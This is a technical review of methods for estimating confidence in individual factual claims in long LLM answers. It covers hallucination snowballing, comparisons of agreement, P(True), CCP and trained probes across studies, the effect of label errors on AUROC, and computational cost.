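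The test set contained only 57 error starts, and each result comes from a single training run, so the gap between the best scores, 0.242 and 0.221, could easily be due to chance. Gupta and Buscaldi call the evidence preliminary. They chose the ten parts of the network by comparing average activations for correct and false text, but in a later check on SmolLM2, ten random parts worked at least as well by most measures. The study supports the more modest conclusion from the larger experiment that an outside model can find errors about as well as the model that wrote them.

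A commercial service may hide its model's activations, but anyone can pass its answers through an open model and probe that instead, which removes one of the main limits on white-box methods. The largest model that wrote answers in these experiments was Llama-3.3-70B, so it is uncertain how well an open model can check a much stronger commercial one. The open model will more often fail to recognize the stronger model's true statements as true. It could also catch errors that the other model made with full confidence, if it learned the correct fact. If both models learned from the same mistaken web pages that Madonna has 20 Grammys, neither one's activations are likely to reveal the error.

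## How earlier text changes confidence in later claims

A token's probability is conditional on all the text before it, including the claims the model has already made. If one of those claims is false, another false claim can be consistent with it and get a high probability. Confidence scores based on token probabilities in the answer therefore tend to be too high for claims that build on an earlier mistake.

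### Conditional and overall probability

The model that Fan and colleagues tested called the racing car designer Rory Byrne an architect. Suppose a model gives this claim, A, a probability of 0.4, and then adds claim B, that Byrne studied architecture. If A is true, B has a probability of 0.95. If A is false, B has a probability of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.) The overall probability of B is

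P(B) = P(A) × P(B | A) + P(not A) × P(B | not A) = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41

After writing A, however, the model continues as if A were true, so its token probabilities show 0.95 for B. A reader who saw 0.4 for A and 0.95 for B would check A and trust B, although the two claims are about equally likely to be true.

The 0.95 is the correct probability of B given that A is true. The overall probability, 0.41, can't be calculated from the token probabilities in B, because it also depends on P(B | not A), and Byrne has no other profession anywhere in the answer. CCP has the same limitation, because once "architect" is in the text, the alternatives to "architecture" have little probability left.

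New samples also include biographies that don't call Byrne an architect. If a model wrote 100 new biographies that all covered his studies, about 40 would call him an architect. Of those, 38 would say he studied architecture, as would three of the other 60. The total is 41, which matches the overall probability.

### Snowballing

Snowballing is a model's tendency to add false claims that fit an error it has already made. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named it in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, where they tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, they asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. In the second, they asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, they listed 12 flights and asked whether these connected two cities,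 and the flights never did.

The prompt did not require an immediate answer, but ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time. The models could not work through a multi-step problem in a single token, so many of these answers were wrong, and the models then justified them. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9,677 is prime and said it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model, in a new session, about the false justification from each wrong answer.

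| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false justifications recognized | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false justifications recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | 64% | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |

The published averages for recognition are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. ChatGPT's average should be about 66%, because the paper reports 69% for the senator questions but its own counts give 64%. Both averages may also overstate recognition. The correct answer to every divisibility check, such as "Is 9,677 divisible by 13?", was "No", so a model that tended to answer "No" would do well on the prime number questions.

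When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, most of the wrong answers disappeared. ChatGPT's error rate fell from 68% to 0.4% on questions about prime numbers, and GPT-4's fell from 88% to 4% on questions about flights. Current reasoning models work through a problem before answering without being prompted, so they should mostly avoid this kind of error. But later text also depends on the reasoning that comes before it. GPT-4 still got 58 questions wrong, and in 55 of them its explanation contained a claim that it rejected when asked about it separately.

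Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that it is very common for reasoning models to state a false fact partway through their reasoning even though they have learned the correct one. An experiment with obscure facts, described below, found almost no such errors.

### Why ranking gets worse later in an answer

Fadeeva and colleagues computed AUROC for the claims in the first two sentences of each biography, then the first five, then all of them. AUROC fell for every method as the number of sentences increased. Each group includes the earlier ones, so AUROC for late claims alone is probably lower than for whole biographies.

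*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes the lower accuracy of long answers to "facts exhaustion", in which a model starts with well-known facts and then has to move on to harder ones. The paper also lists two other possible reasons: errors may lead to more errors, and a long text may be harder for the model to continue accurately.

All three would explain why late claims are more often false, as they were in Vicuna 13b's biographies. But AUROC falls only if the scores of true and false claims overlap more, which a larger share of false claims does not cause by itself. The overlap could grow because the model is confident in false claims that fit an earlier error, or because the true claims that come late are obscure and get low probabilities. The biography results fit both explanations.

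In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how error rates change within an answer for 11 open models with reasoning mode off. Claude labelled the claims using web search, and no human checked the labels. The table shows four of the models on LongFact++. The last column is the approximate product of the other two.

| Model | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end |
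|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27% | 87% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

Chakrabarti's results show that even a model that starts accurately makes noticeably more errors later in an answer. Chakrabarti also concludes that bigger models are less reliable, but this depends on measuring the rise in errors relative to a starting error rate that shrinks with size. In percentage points, the rise is largest for the 4B model, at about 23, and is about 17 for the 32B model. The largest model also makes far fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smallest makes at the start.

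### Whether one error causes the next

False claims tend to follow other false claims. For Qwen3-8B, the chance that a claim was false was about 0.29 after a true claim and 0.50 after a false one, a ratio of 1.71. For the 0.6B model, the ratio was only 1.08. To control for topic difficulty, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on answers that contained both true and false claims, and the effect remained.

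That check removes only part of the problem, because mixed answers still differ in difficulty. Suppose two answers are equally long, 20% of the claims in one and 60% in the other are false, and no claim affects any other. When the claims are pooled, the chance of an error is 50% after a false claim and 33% after a true one, a ratio of 1.5 without any snowballing. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey of reasoning models, makes the related point that a repeated error does not show that the model reused the earlier one.

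Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were generating text. Wherever a stronger model's next-token predictions differed sharply from the original model's, the procedure reduced the spread of these differences across the possible tokens while keeping their average the same. This lowered the share of false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Applying it only between a false claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But the stronger model also adds information about which words are likely to be wrong, so these reductions do not prove that the first error caused the others.

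The same study provides the clearest evidence that the confidence signal itself weakens. Token entropy jumped at the first false claim in an answer and lost half of that rise within one token, while the disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Semantic entropy was also 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first false claim in a run, so a fixed threshold would miss more of the follow-on errors. It is less clear how much this worsens the ranking of claims, because these figures cover only false claims, and entropy may also be lower on true claims that come late in an answer.

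### Replacing the first error

A more direct test is to change the first error and see what the model writes next. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) asked three models 200 obscure factual questions. One of the models was Qwen3.6-27B, which reasons before it answers. They kept 111 answers in which the model stated a wrong fact and then built on it. For each one, they cut the answer off at the wrong fact, inserted the correct one, and let the model continue. They also did this with a different wrong fact, and asked the question again in a separate session.

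With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. The continuations were about as long as before, so the drop was not simply due to the models writing less. But the different wrong fact reduced later errors just as much, so the drop is not strong evidence for snowballing. In the 97 cases where the model continued after both replacements, 45% of the answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the wrong one, a difference well within chance.

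According to Sadi and colleagues, two explanations remain. Any replacement may break up a story that the original error supported, or some of the later errors may have been unrelated to the first. The way the answers were selected probably matters too, because each had to contain a wrong fact with further claims built on it. Almost any new continuation would therefore be likely to contain fewer errors than the original.

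When asked separately, the models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues' models could usually identify their false justifications as false, whereas these models mostly lacked the relevant fact. The difference probably comes from the questions, since checking whether 13 divides a number requires only arithmetic. Asking about a claim separately can therefore expose an error that the model has the information to correct. For an obscure fact, the separate answers will at best vary. Most of the 111 answers also came from a 7-billion-parameter model, and only 21 came from Qwen3.6-27B.

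### Scoring in place, alone or in fresh samples

What a method inherits from an earlier error depends on what the model has read when it produces the score:

| Method | What the model has read | Does a false claim A raise the score of B? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities in the answer | The prompt and all text before B | Yes |
| New continuations from just before B | The same | Yes |
| P(True) or a stated number, with the answer shown | The whole answer | Often |
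| A question about B in a new session | Only the question | Only if the question repeats A |
| New answers to the original prompt | Only the prompt | Only if the new answers repeat A |

The second and last rows both use resampling but give different results. SelfCheckGPT's samples start from the prompt, before the original error, so they contain it only if the model makes the same mistake again. Chakrabarti argues that SelfCheckGPT should miss follow-on errors just as token entropy does, because both depend only on the model's own probabilities, but that shared dependence doesn't mean they miss the same errors. If the model called Byrne an architect with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.4, B would appear in about 90% of new biographies, and resampling would hardly help.

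Hidden states also depend on the earlier text. But if the labelled errors used to train a probe include follow-on errors, the probe could learn to recognize them even when the model is confident.

An experiment by Sadi and colleagues suggests that text in the prompt can strongly influence a model's judgement. They gave small models a list of statements that included one falsehood, such as Sydney being the capital of Australia, and then asked about that fact. Pythia-2.8B repeated the falsehood in 264 of 279 tests on facts it had answered correctly without the list. Mamba-2.8B, trained on the same data but built without attention, did so 210 times. The researchers had told the models, in the prompt's worked examples, to answer only from the text, so a current model judging a biography it had written would probably be harder to mislead.

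Fan and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of three ways of scoring the same biographies. The table gives the AUROC for each method. CCP scores each claim where it appears in the text, the second method uses the entropy of answers to separate questions, and the third uses the share of new samples that imply the claim.

| Model | In place (CCP) | Alone (answer entropy) | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
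| Llama 3.1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Mistral | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Fresh samples do best for every model. Separate questions clearly beat CCP on three models but perform about the same as CCP on the two Llamas. The comparison does not isolate the effect of context, because answer entropy, unlike the share of samples, does not measure whether the new answers agree with the claim.

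Removing the context can also cause problems. Names become ambiguous, so decontextualization has to add a description, which can reintroduce the error. For example, "Where did the architect Rory Byrne study?" presupposes that he is an architect, so the model may answer with a school of architecture. "What did Rory Byrne study?" avoids this but may not identify the right person.

Earlier text can also be good evidence for a later claim. ChatGPT was almost always right about whether a number was prime when it worked through the steps first, so its confidence in the conclusion would have been justified. It was wrong about two times in three when asked for the same conclusion without the steps. A claim taken out of a sound argument may therefore get a low score only because the argument is missing.

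One compromise is to keep the source material and remove only the model's own answer. Zhang and colleagues did this for the flights, where the new session included the full list but not the route the model had proposed.

### Modelling the links between claims

Another approach leaves each claim in its context and corrects its score for doubt about earlier claims. The simplest correction multiplies the claim's score by the probability that the earlier claim is true. For Byrne, 0.4 × 0.95 gives 0.38, the probability that both claims are true, which is close to B's overall probability of 0.41. But suppose the next claim gives his year of birth and has a probability of 0.95 whatever his profession. Multiplying would wrongly lower that score to 0.38 too. A correction therefore has to account for which claims depend on which.

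Existing methods use rough substitutes for this information. IUQ uses the distance between claims, whether or not neighbouring claims are related, and RAUQ uses attention to the preceding token. Vazhentsev and colleagues mention two earlier methods that also use attention to carry uncertainty from earlier text to later text. One of these, Trainable Attention-Based Dependency, learns from labelled examples and works well on tasks like those it was trained on, but transfers poorly to others.

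In RAUQ, doubt about one token affects only the tokens soon after it. With α at 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.6, as in the earlier example, the previous token's confidence is multiplied by 0.48 at each step, so after ten tokens its influence is less than a thousandth of what it was. Doubt about "architect" could affect the next few words but would have almost no effect by the next sentence. The method is therefore better suited to errors within a name or phrase than to a false premise that runs through a whole biography.

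More elaborate models of these links have not clearly helped so far. In *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) collected about 347,000 answers from six reasoning models and split the reasoning into chunks. Some of their classifiers read the chunks' hidden states in order, and others treated the chunks as a graph, linked by order, logic or similar meaning. The classifiers that modelled structure had the lowest calibration error, at 0.148, but the best AUROC, 0.672, came from one that just read the text. The graphs did not reliably outperform simpler sequence models. These scores were for final answers, so the study does not test whether such links would help rank the claims within a biography.

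## Which signals best separate true from false claims

Confidence signals can be compared fairly only on the same claims, with the same true and false labels. In such comparisons, agreement across whole resampled answers usually ranks claims best when it is included. Many comparisons omit it, so a weaker signal comes first.

### Agreement, P(True) and stated numbers

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) compares five scores on biographies, LongFact questions and WildHallu subjects. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and labelled them using evidence from Wikipedia and Google Search. The scores are:

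- agreement, the share of sampled answers that support the claim;
- agreement without omissions, which divides the number of supporting samples by the number that either support or contradict the claim;
- P(True) for the claim alone;
- P(True) with context, where the model also sees the passage or prompt behind the claim;
- a stated number from 0 to 10.

The table gives the average AUROC over Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B.

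| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.829 | 0.798 | 0.819 |
| P(True) with context | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.815 |
| P(True), claim alone | 0.751 | 0.704 | 0.782 |
| Stated number | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.728 |
| Agreement without omissions | 0.649 | 0.610 | 0.647 |

Agreement scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama 3 on WildHallu, where P(True) with context scored 0.835 and agreement scored 0.820.

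Agreement across samples goes from the best score to the worst if it ignores samples that omit the claim. If only one sample out of ten mentions Madonna's Emmy, and that sample confirms it, agreement without omissions is 1/1, the same as for a birthplace that all ten samples confirm. Plain agreement, which counts all ten samples, gives the Emmy 0.1 and the birthplace 1.

The picture changes with larger models:

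| Model | Biographies: agreement | Biographies: stated | LongFact: agreement | LongFact: stated | WildHallu: agreement | WildHallu: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.669 | 0.820 | 0.798 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 | 0.732 | 0.737 | 0.742 | 0.783 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.626 | 0.825 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 | 0.716 | 0.766 | 0.771 | 0.777 | 0.792 |

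On biographies, agreement keeps a lead of about 0.1 over stated confidence even for the largest models. On the other two sets, stated confidence catches up as models get larger and ends slightly ahead, partly because it improves and partly because agreement gets worse. Larger models may repeat their remaining errors more consistently, or a single sample may not have room for all the true details they could give. The study does not test either explanation. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so stated confidence may do even better relative to agreement on current models.

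### Adapting methods made for short answers

Most confidence methods were made for a question with a short answer. A claim from a biography has no question of its own, so Bakman and colleagues tried three ways of supplying one for their 19 methods:

- Naive application keeps the original request and treats the claim as the whole answer. The method scores "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards" as a reply to "Tell me a bio of Madonna".
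- Question generation turns the claim into a question and scores the claim as the answer.
- Question-answer generation, the version described in the section on token probabilities, scores the model's own answer to that question and rejects the claim if the two disagree.

Question-answer generation generally worked best and naive application worst. One likely reason is that some methods, including semantic entropy, do not depend on the particular answer they are given. With those methods, only question-answer generation compares the claim with the model's current output.

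The test used 50 biographies and 50 LongFact answers from each of two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini split every answer into claims in two passes, because one pass often left several facts in a claim. Each model and question set yielded between 1,049 and 1,780 claims. SAFE labeled the claims by having a language model search Google for evidence and judge each one.

Bakman and colleagues measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Take five claims with scores of 0.9 (true), 0.8 (true), 0.7 (false), 0.6 (true) and 0.3 (false), and discard them one at a time from the lowest score up. The share of true claims among those left is 0.60 at the start, then 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.803. An ideal score would discard both false claims first, for an average of 0.870. Random discarding stays at 0.600 on average. The ratio is

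PRR = (0.803 − 0.600)/(0.870 − 0.600) = 0.75

PRR was noticeably lower for claims than for short answers, and lower on LongFact than on biographies.

*TruthTorchLM* (Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives AUROC values for many of the same methods, apparently on the same biographies, since the numbers of claims match. The table shows a selection, with Llama-3-8B's results on TriviaQA for comparison.

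| Method | Evidence it uses | TriviaQA, Llama | Claims, Llama | Claims, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own number | 0.759 | 0.698 | 0.717 |
| Eccentricity | How far apart sampled answers are in meaning | 0.809 | 0.695 | 0.671 |
| Semantic entropy | Spread of sampled answers over meanings | 0.799 | 0.682 | 0.681 |
| LARS | Token probabilities, read by a trained network | 0.861 | 0.677 | 0.640 |
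| P(True) | Probability of "True" | 0.727 | 0.670 | 0.658 |
| MARS | Token probabilities, weighted by importance | 0.763 | 0.660 | 0.655 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, read by a trained network | 0.850 | 0.651 | – |
| INSIDE | Spread of hidden states across samples | 0.711 | 0.636 | – |

On TriviaQA, the methods in the table have AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.86. On claims from the same model's biographies, all 15 methods tested fall between 0.64 and 0.70. If 30% of the claims were false, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.013, or more after accounting for claims that come from the same biography. The ranking of the methods in the middle is therefore not very informative, although the differences between them are somewhat more reliable than these errors suggest because all the methods scored the same claims. Stated confidence is clearly ahead only on GPT-4o-mini.

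LARS and SAPLMA, the two trained methods, rank first and second on TriviaQA but eighth and thirteenth on Llama's claims. Bakman and colleagues trained both on short answers to trivia and mathematics questions. When Shelmanov and colleagues instead trained SAPLMA on claims from biographies, it outperformed every token-probability score in their tests. This suggests that SAPLMA's low rank on Llama's claims reflects its training data more than a weakness in hidden states as a signal.

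Stated confidence ranks first in *TruthTorchLM* but second to last in the atomic calibration study, although its AUROC for Llama 3 8B on biographies is nearly the same in both, at 0.70 and 0.71. The rankings differ because the studies compare it with different methods. The resampling methods in *TruthTorchLM* reach at most 0.70, while agreement with whole sampled biographies reaches 0.83 in the other study. Yaldiz and colleagues do not state which adaptation of resampling they used, but methods of this type normally compare short answers to a question about the claim. Both Bouchard and colleagues and Fan and colleagues found that such questions worked much less well than whole answers. Stated confidence probably ranked first in *TruthTorchLM* because the strongest form of resampling was not tested.

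### Token probabilities against P(True)

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, left resampling out of their test on claims, arguing that sampled texts may diverge too much and miss some of the claims. The results for plain agreement suggest that they didn't need to worry about this, because a claim's absence from a sample is itself useful evidence.

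Their test covers biographies of 100 people in four languages, with 1,031 to 3,104 claims per setting. GPT-4 split the text into claims and labelled them, reasoning step by step before each verdict. The benchmark drops claims GPT-4 could not decide, which were never more than 8%. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | English, Mistral 7B | English, Jais 13B | Arabic, Jais 13B | Russian, Vikhr 7B | Chinese, Yi 6B |
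|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

CCP performs best in every case except Chinese, where it ties with P(True). Pointwise mutual information, which compares a token's probability with and without the prompt, never does better than guessing, so a token is apparently no more likely to be correct when the prompt makes it much more probable.

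P(True) does much worse here than in the atomic calibration study, where it had an AUROC of 0.75 on biographies by a Mistral 7B model. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that small models cannot yet assess their own knowledge, but that would not explain the gap between two models of the same size and family. The two studies also used different prompts and labels, and P(True) may be sensitive to both.

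Several of the people who built this benchmark also developed CCP, which gives CCP an advantage that the table does not show. Dentan and colleagues provide a more independent check, since they were testing a rival method of their own and still found CCP slightly ahead. Neither test included agreement across whole answers, which beat CCP by a wide margin in Fan and colleagues' results.

### Combining signals

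Two signals are worth combining if they are wrong about different claims. In the invented Madonna samples, the false claim about an Emmy and the true one about philanthropic work both have an agreement score of 0.2. If the model's stated confidence is 0.4 for the Emmy and 0.9 for the philanthropic work, averaging the two signals gives 0.30 and 0.55, so the true claim ranks higher.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* gives some evidence that the signals differ in this way. Agreement correlates only weakly with P(True) and stated confidence, which correlate more strongly with each other. P(True) and stated confidence also decline over the course of an answer, while agreement is lowest in the middle. The study's explanation is that answers tend to open and close with general statements, such as that someone made an impact in their field, which many samples repeat.

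The study then combines agreement *s* with the stated number *t* for Llama 3 8B. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.831 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
| Stated number | 0.711 | 0.669 | 0.798 |
| Product, *s* × *t* | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average, α*s* + (1 − α)*t* | 0.844 | 0.799 | 0.870 |
| Weighted average adjusted for disagreement | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.883 |

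The adjusted version, called AdjustedAlpha, changes the weight α to α + γ(*t* − *s*), where γ is a small constant such as 0.1. Multiplying this out gives

α*s* + (1 − α)*t* − γ(*t* − *s*)²

so the method takes the ordinary weighted average and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. With γ at 0.1, the penalty is at most 0.1. It lowers the Madonna scores above from 0.30 to 0.296 and from 0.55 to 0.501.

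Simply combining the signals produces most of the improvement. Multiplying the two signals, which needs no tuning, gains 0.01 on biographies, 0.02 on LongFact and 0.05 on WildHallu. On WildHallu, the two signals are almost equally good on their own. Adjusting for disagreement improves the weighted average's score by about 0.01. Pairing two signals of the same type, such as P(True) and the stated number, did not improve calibration.

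Another of the study's methods, DampedFusion, multiplies the weighted average by 1 − *k*|*t* − *s*|. With the suggested *k* of 0.02, this lowers a score by at most 2%. Yet the calibration error on biographies is 0.109 for the weighted average and 0.050 for DampedFusion. Most of that drop must come from differences in how the study tuned α or *k*.

Bakman and colleagues combined all 19 of their methods, but only on short answers. The methods score answers on different scales, so they used 100 labelled answers to convert the scores to a common scale. For GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, averaging the rescaled scores gave a PRR of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. Averaging did not help Llama-3-8B on the same questions, and on mathematics problems it did worse than the best single method for both models. A linear model that learns a weight for each rescaled score matched or beat the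 best single method in all four cases, by up to 0.04. It is uncertain whether combining this many methods would help as much on claims, where each method performs much worse on its own.

### How wrong labels lower AUROC

The formula from the SALT study assumed that the same share of labels is wrong among true and false claims. In practice, the two shares can be very different. Suppose that a share *a* of the claims labelled true are really false, and a share *b* of those labelled false are really true. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score and *A* is the real AUROC, a pair made of one claim from each group can be one of four types:

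| Labelled true, but really | Labelled false, but really | Share of pairs | Chance that the claim labelled true scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) | *A* |
| True | True | (1 − *a*)*b* | 1/2 |
| False | False | *a*(1 − *b*) | 1/2 |
| False | True | *ab* | 1 − *A* |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

observed AUROC = (1 − *a* − *b*)*A* + (*a* + *b*)/2

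Suppose 80 of 100 claims are true, and a judge wrongly rejects 7 of those and accepts 4 of the 20 false ones. It labels 77 claims true and 23 false, so the share of wrong labels is 4/77, or 0.05, among those it calls true (*a*) and 7/23, or 0.30, among those it calls false (*b*). A real AUROC of 0.90 then appears as 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.175, or 0.76, when measured against the judge's labels. The judge is right about 89% of the claims, but almost a third of its "false" labels are wrong because true claims are far more common.

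Such errors shrink the measured gap between two methods but do not change their order. In the example, a real difference of 0.10 would appear as 0.065.

Vashurin and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human ones. GPT-4 was right on 98% of 97 English claims and on 89% of the claims in each of the other three languages (samples of 100 to 275). Part of CCP's weaker performance in Russian and Chinese may therefore come from labeling errors.

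FActScore agreed with human annotators on only 77% of claims in Fadeeva and colleagues' audit. If 23% of the claims labeled true and 23% of those labeled false are mislabeled, a true AUROC of 0.90 would be measured as 0.72, and one of 0.74 as 0.63. For English biographies by a Mistral 7B model, CCP had an AUROC of 0.74 with GPT-4's labels and 0.66 with FActScore's. Label errors alone could explain that gap, although the two studies also used different biographies.

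However, the errors are sometimes related to the score. On the 100 claims in the FActScore audit, CCP's AUROC was 0.78 against human labels. The overall error rate is a weighted average of *a* and *b*, so their sum must be at least 0.23. The formula therefore predicts an AUROC of at most 0.72 against FActScore's labels, but the actual AUROC was 0.74. With so few claims, the difference may be due to chance, but FActScore and CCP may also tend to reject the same true claims, such as those about obscure facts.

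The mismatch is much larger for Obeso and colleagues' labels. They tested their labeller on text with planted errors, and it caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 20% of the entities in ordinary answers are wrong, *a* is about 0.05 and *b* about 0.44, and a perfect score would have an observed AUROC of only 0.75. This limit is at most 0.82, whatever share of entities is wrong. Yet their probes exceeded it, reaching 0.87 to 0.90 on LongFact.

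The labeller may have done better on ordinary answers than in the test. Some of the unchanged entities may also have been wrong already, so flagging them would have been correct. The probes may also have learned some of the labeller's mistakes, since the same labeller provided both the training and the test labels. That would give them an advantage over semantic entropy and CCP, which aren't trained on the labels, without making them better at finding real errors.

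Checking labels by hand can change a result substantially when false claims are rare. Meyer and colleagues overturned 15 of the 20 "contradicted" labels on DeepSeek's claims, so *b* had been 0.75. The formula implies an AUROC of about 0.60 before the correction, compared with the 0.88 they found after it.

### Comparing results across studies

The table lists the main comparisons and some studies of a single method. The figures are AUROC unless the last column names another measure.

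| Study | Signals | Models | Unit | Labels | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* | Agreement, P(True), stated number | Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2 | Claim | GPT-4o with Wikipedia and Google | Agreement, 0.77–0.84 on models up to 8B, before combining |
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Token probabilities, resampling, self-assessment, trained detectors | Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini | Claim | SAFE | Stated confidence, 0.70 and 0.72 |
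| Bakman and colleagues | The same kinds | The same | Claim | SAFE | Question-answer generation as the way to adapt methods (PRR) |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Token probabilities, P(True) | Mistral 7B, Jais 13B, Vikhr 7B, Yi 6B | Claim | GPT-4 | CCP, 0.61–0.74 |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | Token probabilities, trained detectors | Mistral 7B | Claim | GPT-4o | UHead, PR-AUC 0.66 on biographies |
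| Fadeeva and colleagues | Token probabilities | Seven models from 2023 and 2024 | Claim | FActScore or people | CCP, 0.56–0.78 |
| Dentan and colleagues | Token probabilities | 16 open models | Claim | People | CCP, 0.69 |
| Obeso and colleagues | Token probabilities, resampling, probes | Llama-3.3-70B | Entity | Claude with web search | Probe with adapters, 0.90 on LongFact |
| Meyer and colleagues | Stated confidence | DeepSeek Flash | Claim | Claude Sonnet 5 with Wikipedia, partly checked by hand | 0.88, with only five false claims |

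Signals within one row are directly comparable. The results of Yaldiz and colleagues and of Bakman and colleagues are also comparable, because they appear to use the same claims. Ranking signals by the last column is misleading because Obeso and colleagues' 0.90 is for entities instead of claims, and the labels may favour the probe. Meyer and colleagues' 0.88 also comes from claims the model was free to choose.

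PR-AUC is even harder to compare between rows, because its chance level varies with the share of false claims. In Vashurin and colleagues' results, CCP had a higher PR-AUC in Russian (0.80) than on Mistral's English biographies (0.46), although its AUROC was lower in Russian. In the Russian data, 59% of the claims were false, compared with 21% in the English biographies.

A method that appears in several rows can serve as a yardstick. Three studies ran CCP on English biographies by Mistral 7B models:

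| Study | Labels | False claims | CCP's PR-AUC | Share of the distance from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vashurin and colleagues | GPT-4 | 21% | 0.46 | 32% |
| Shelmanov and colleagues | GPT-4o | 29% | 0.50 | 30% |
| Fadeeva and colleagues | FActScore | 29% | 0.34 | 7% |

The two studies that used labels from the GPT-4 family got similar results, while the one that used FActScore's labels differed. Errors in FActScore's labels are the most likely reason, because GPT-4 matched people well in the English audit. A new method tested on GPT-4 labels would therefore score far higher than CCP did in its original paper, even if it were no better than CCP. UHead's 52% is a real improvement over CCP's 30% on that test set, since both were measured on the same claims, but Shelmanov and colleagues designed UHead and trained it on labels from the same source as the test labels.

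Researchers who test their own method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals, so results that go against a team's interest deserve more weight. Yaldiz and colleagues had developed both LARS and MARS, and neither ranked near the top on claims.

The table does not compare the two strongest candidates, a detector trained on long answers and agreement with whole sampled answers, although that comparison would matter most. Shelmanov and colleagues did not test resampling, and Obeso and colleagues tested only short continuations. However, Han, Band and colleagues report that simple probes on claims perform about as well as methods that need many samples.

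## What each method costs to run

The two strongest candidates so far are agreement with whole sampled answers and detectors trained on long answers. Resampling adds computation to every answer, while a detector adds very little but requires someone to label data and train it first.

### Counting the work for 25 claims

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for how many language model calls each method needs beyond the one that wrote the answer, and how many comparisons it needs from an entailment model. In the table, *N* is the number of claims in the answer, *m* the number of samples, *Q* the number of questions per claim, and *U* the number of distinct claims across all the samples. The last two columns use 25 claims, five samples and one question per claim.

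| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons | Generations, 25 claims | Comparisons, 25 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims against whole samples | *m* + 1 | *mN* | 6 | 125 |
| Graph | 3*m* + 1 | *mU* | 16 | about 375 |
| Questions | ((1 + *m*)*Q* + 1)*N* + 1 | *mQN* | 176 | 125 |

The first method generates five samples, makes one call to split the original answer, and compares each of the 25 claims with each sample.

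The graph method also generates five samples, but it has to split all six answers and then merge the lists of claims, which takes five more calls. Bouchard and colleagues found about three times as many distinct claims across the samples as in the original answer, so *U* is about 75. They used ten samples, and five would contain fewer distinct claims, so 375 is probably a little high.

The question method makes one call to split the answer into claims. For each claim, it makes one call to write the question and six to answer it, because it compares one new answer with five others. An answer with 25 claims therefore takes 7 × 25 + 1 = 176 calls. Rewriting the answer from the claims that score well adds one more call to any of the three methods.

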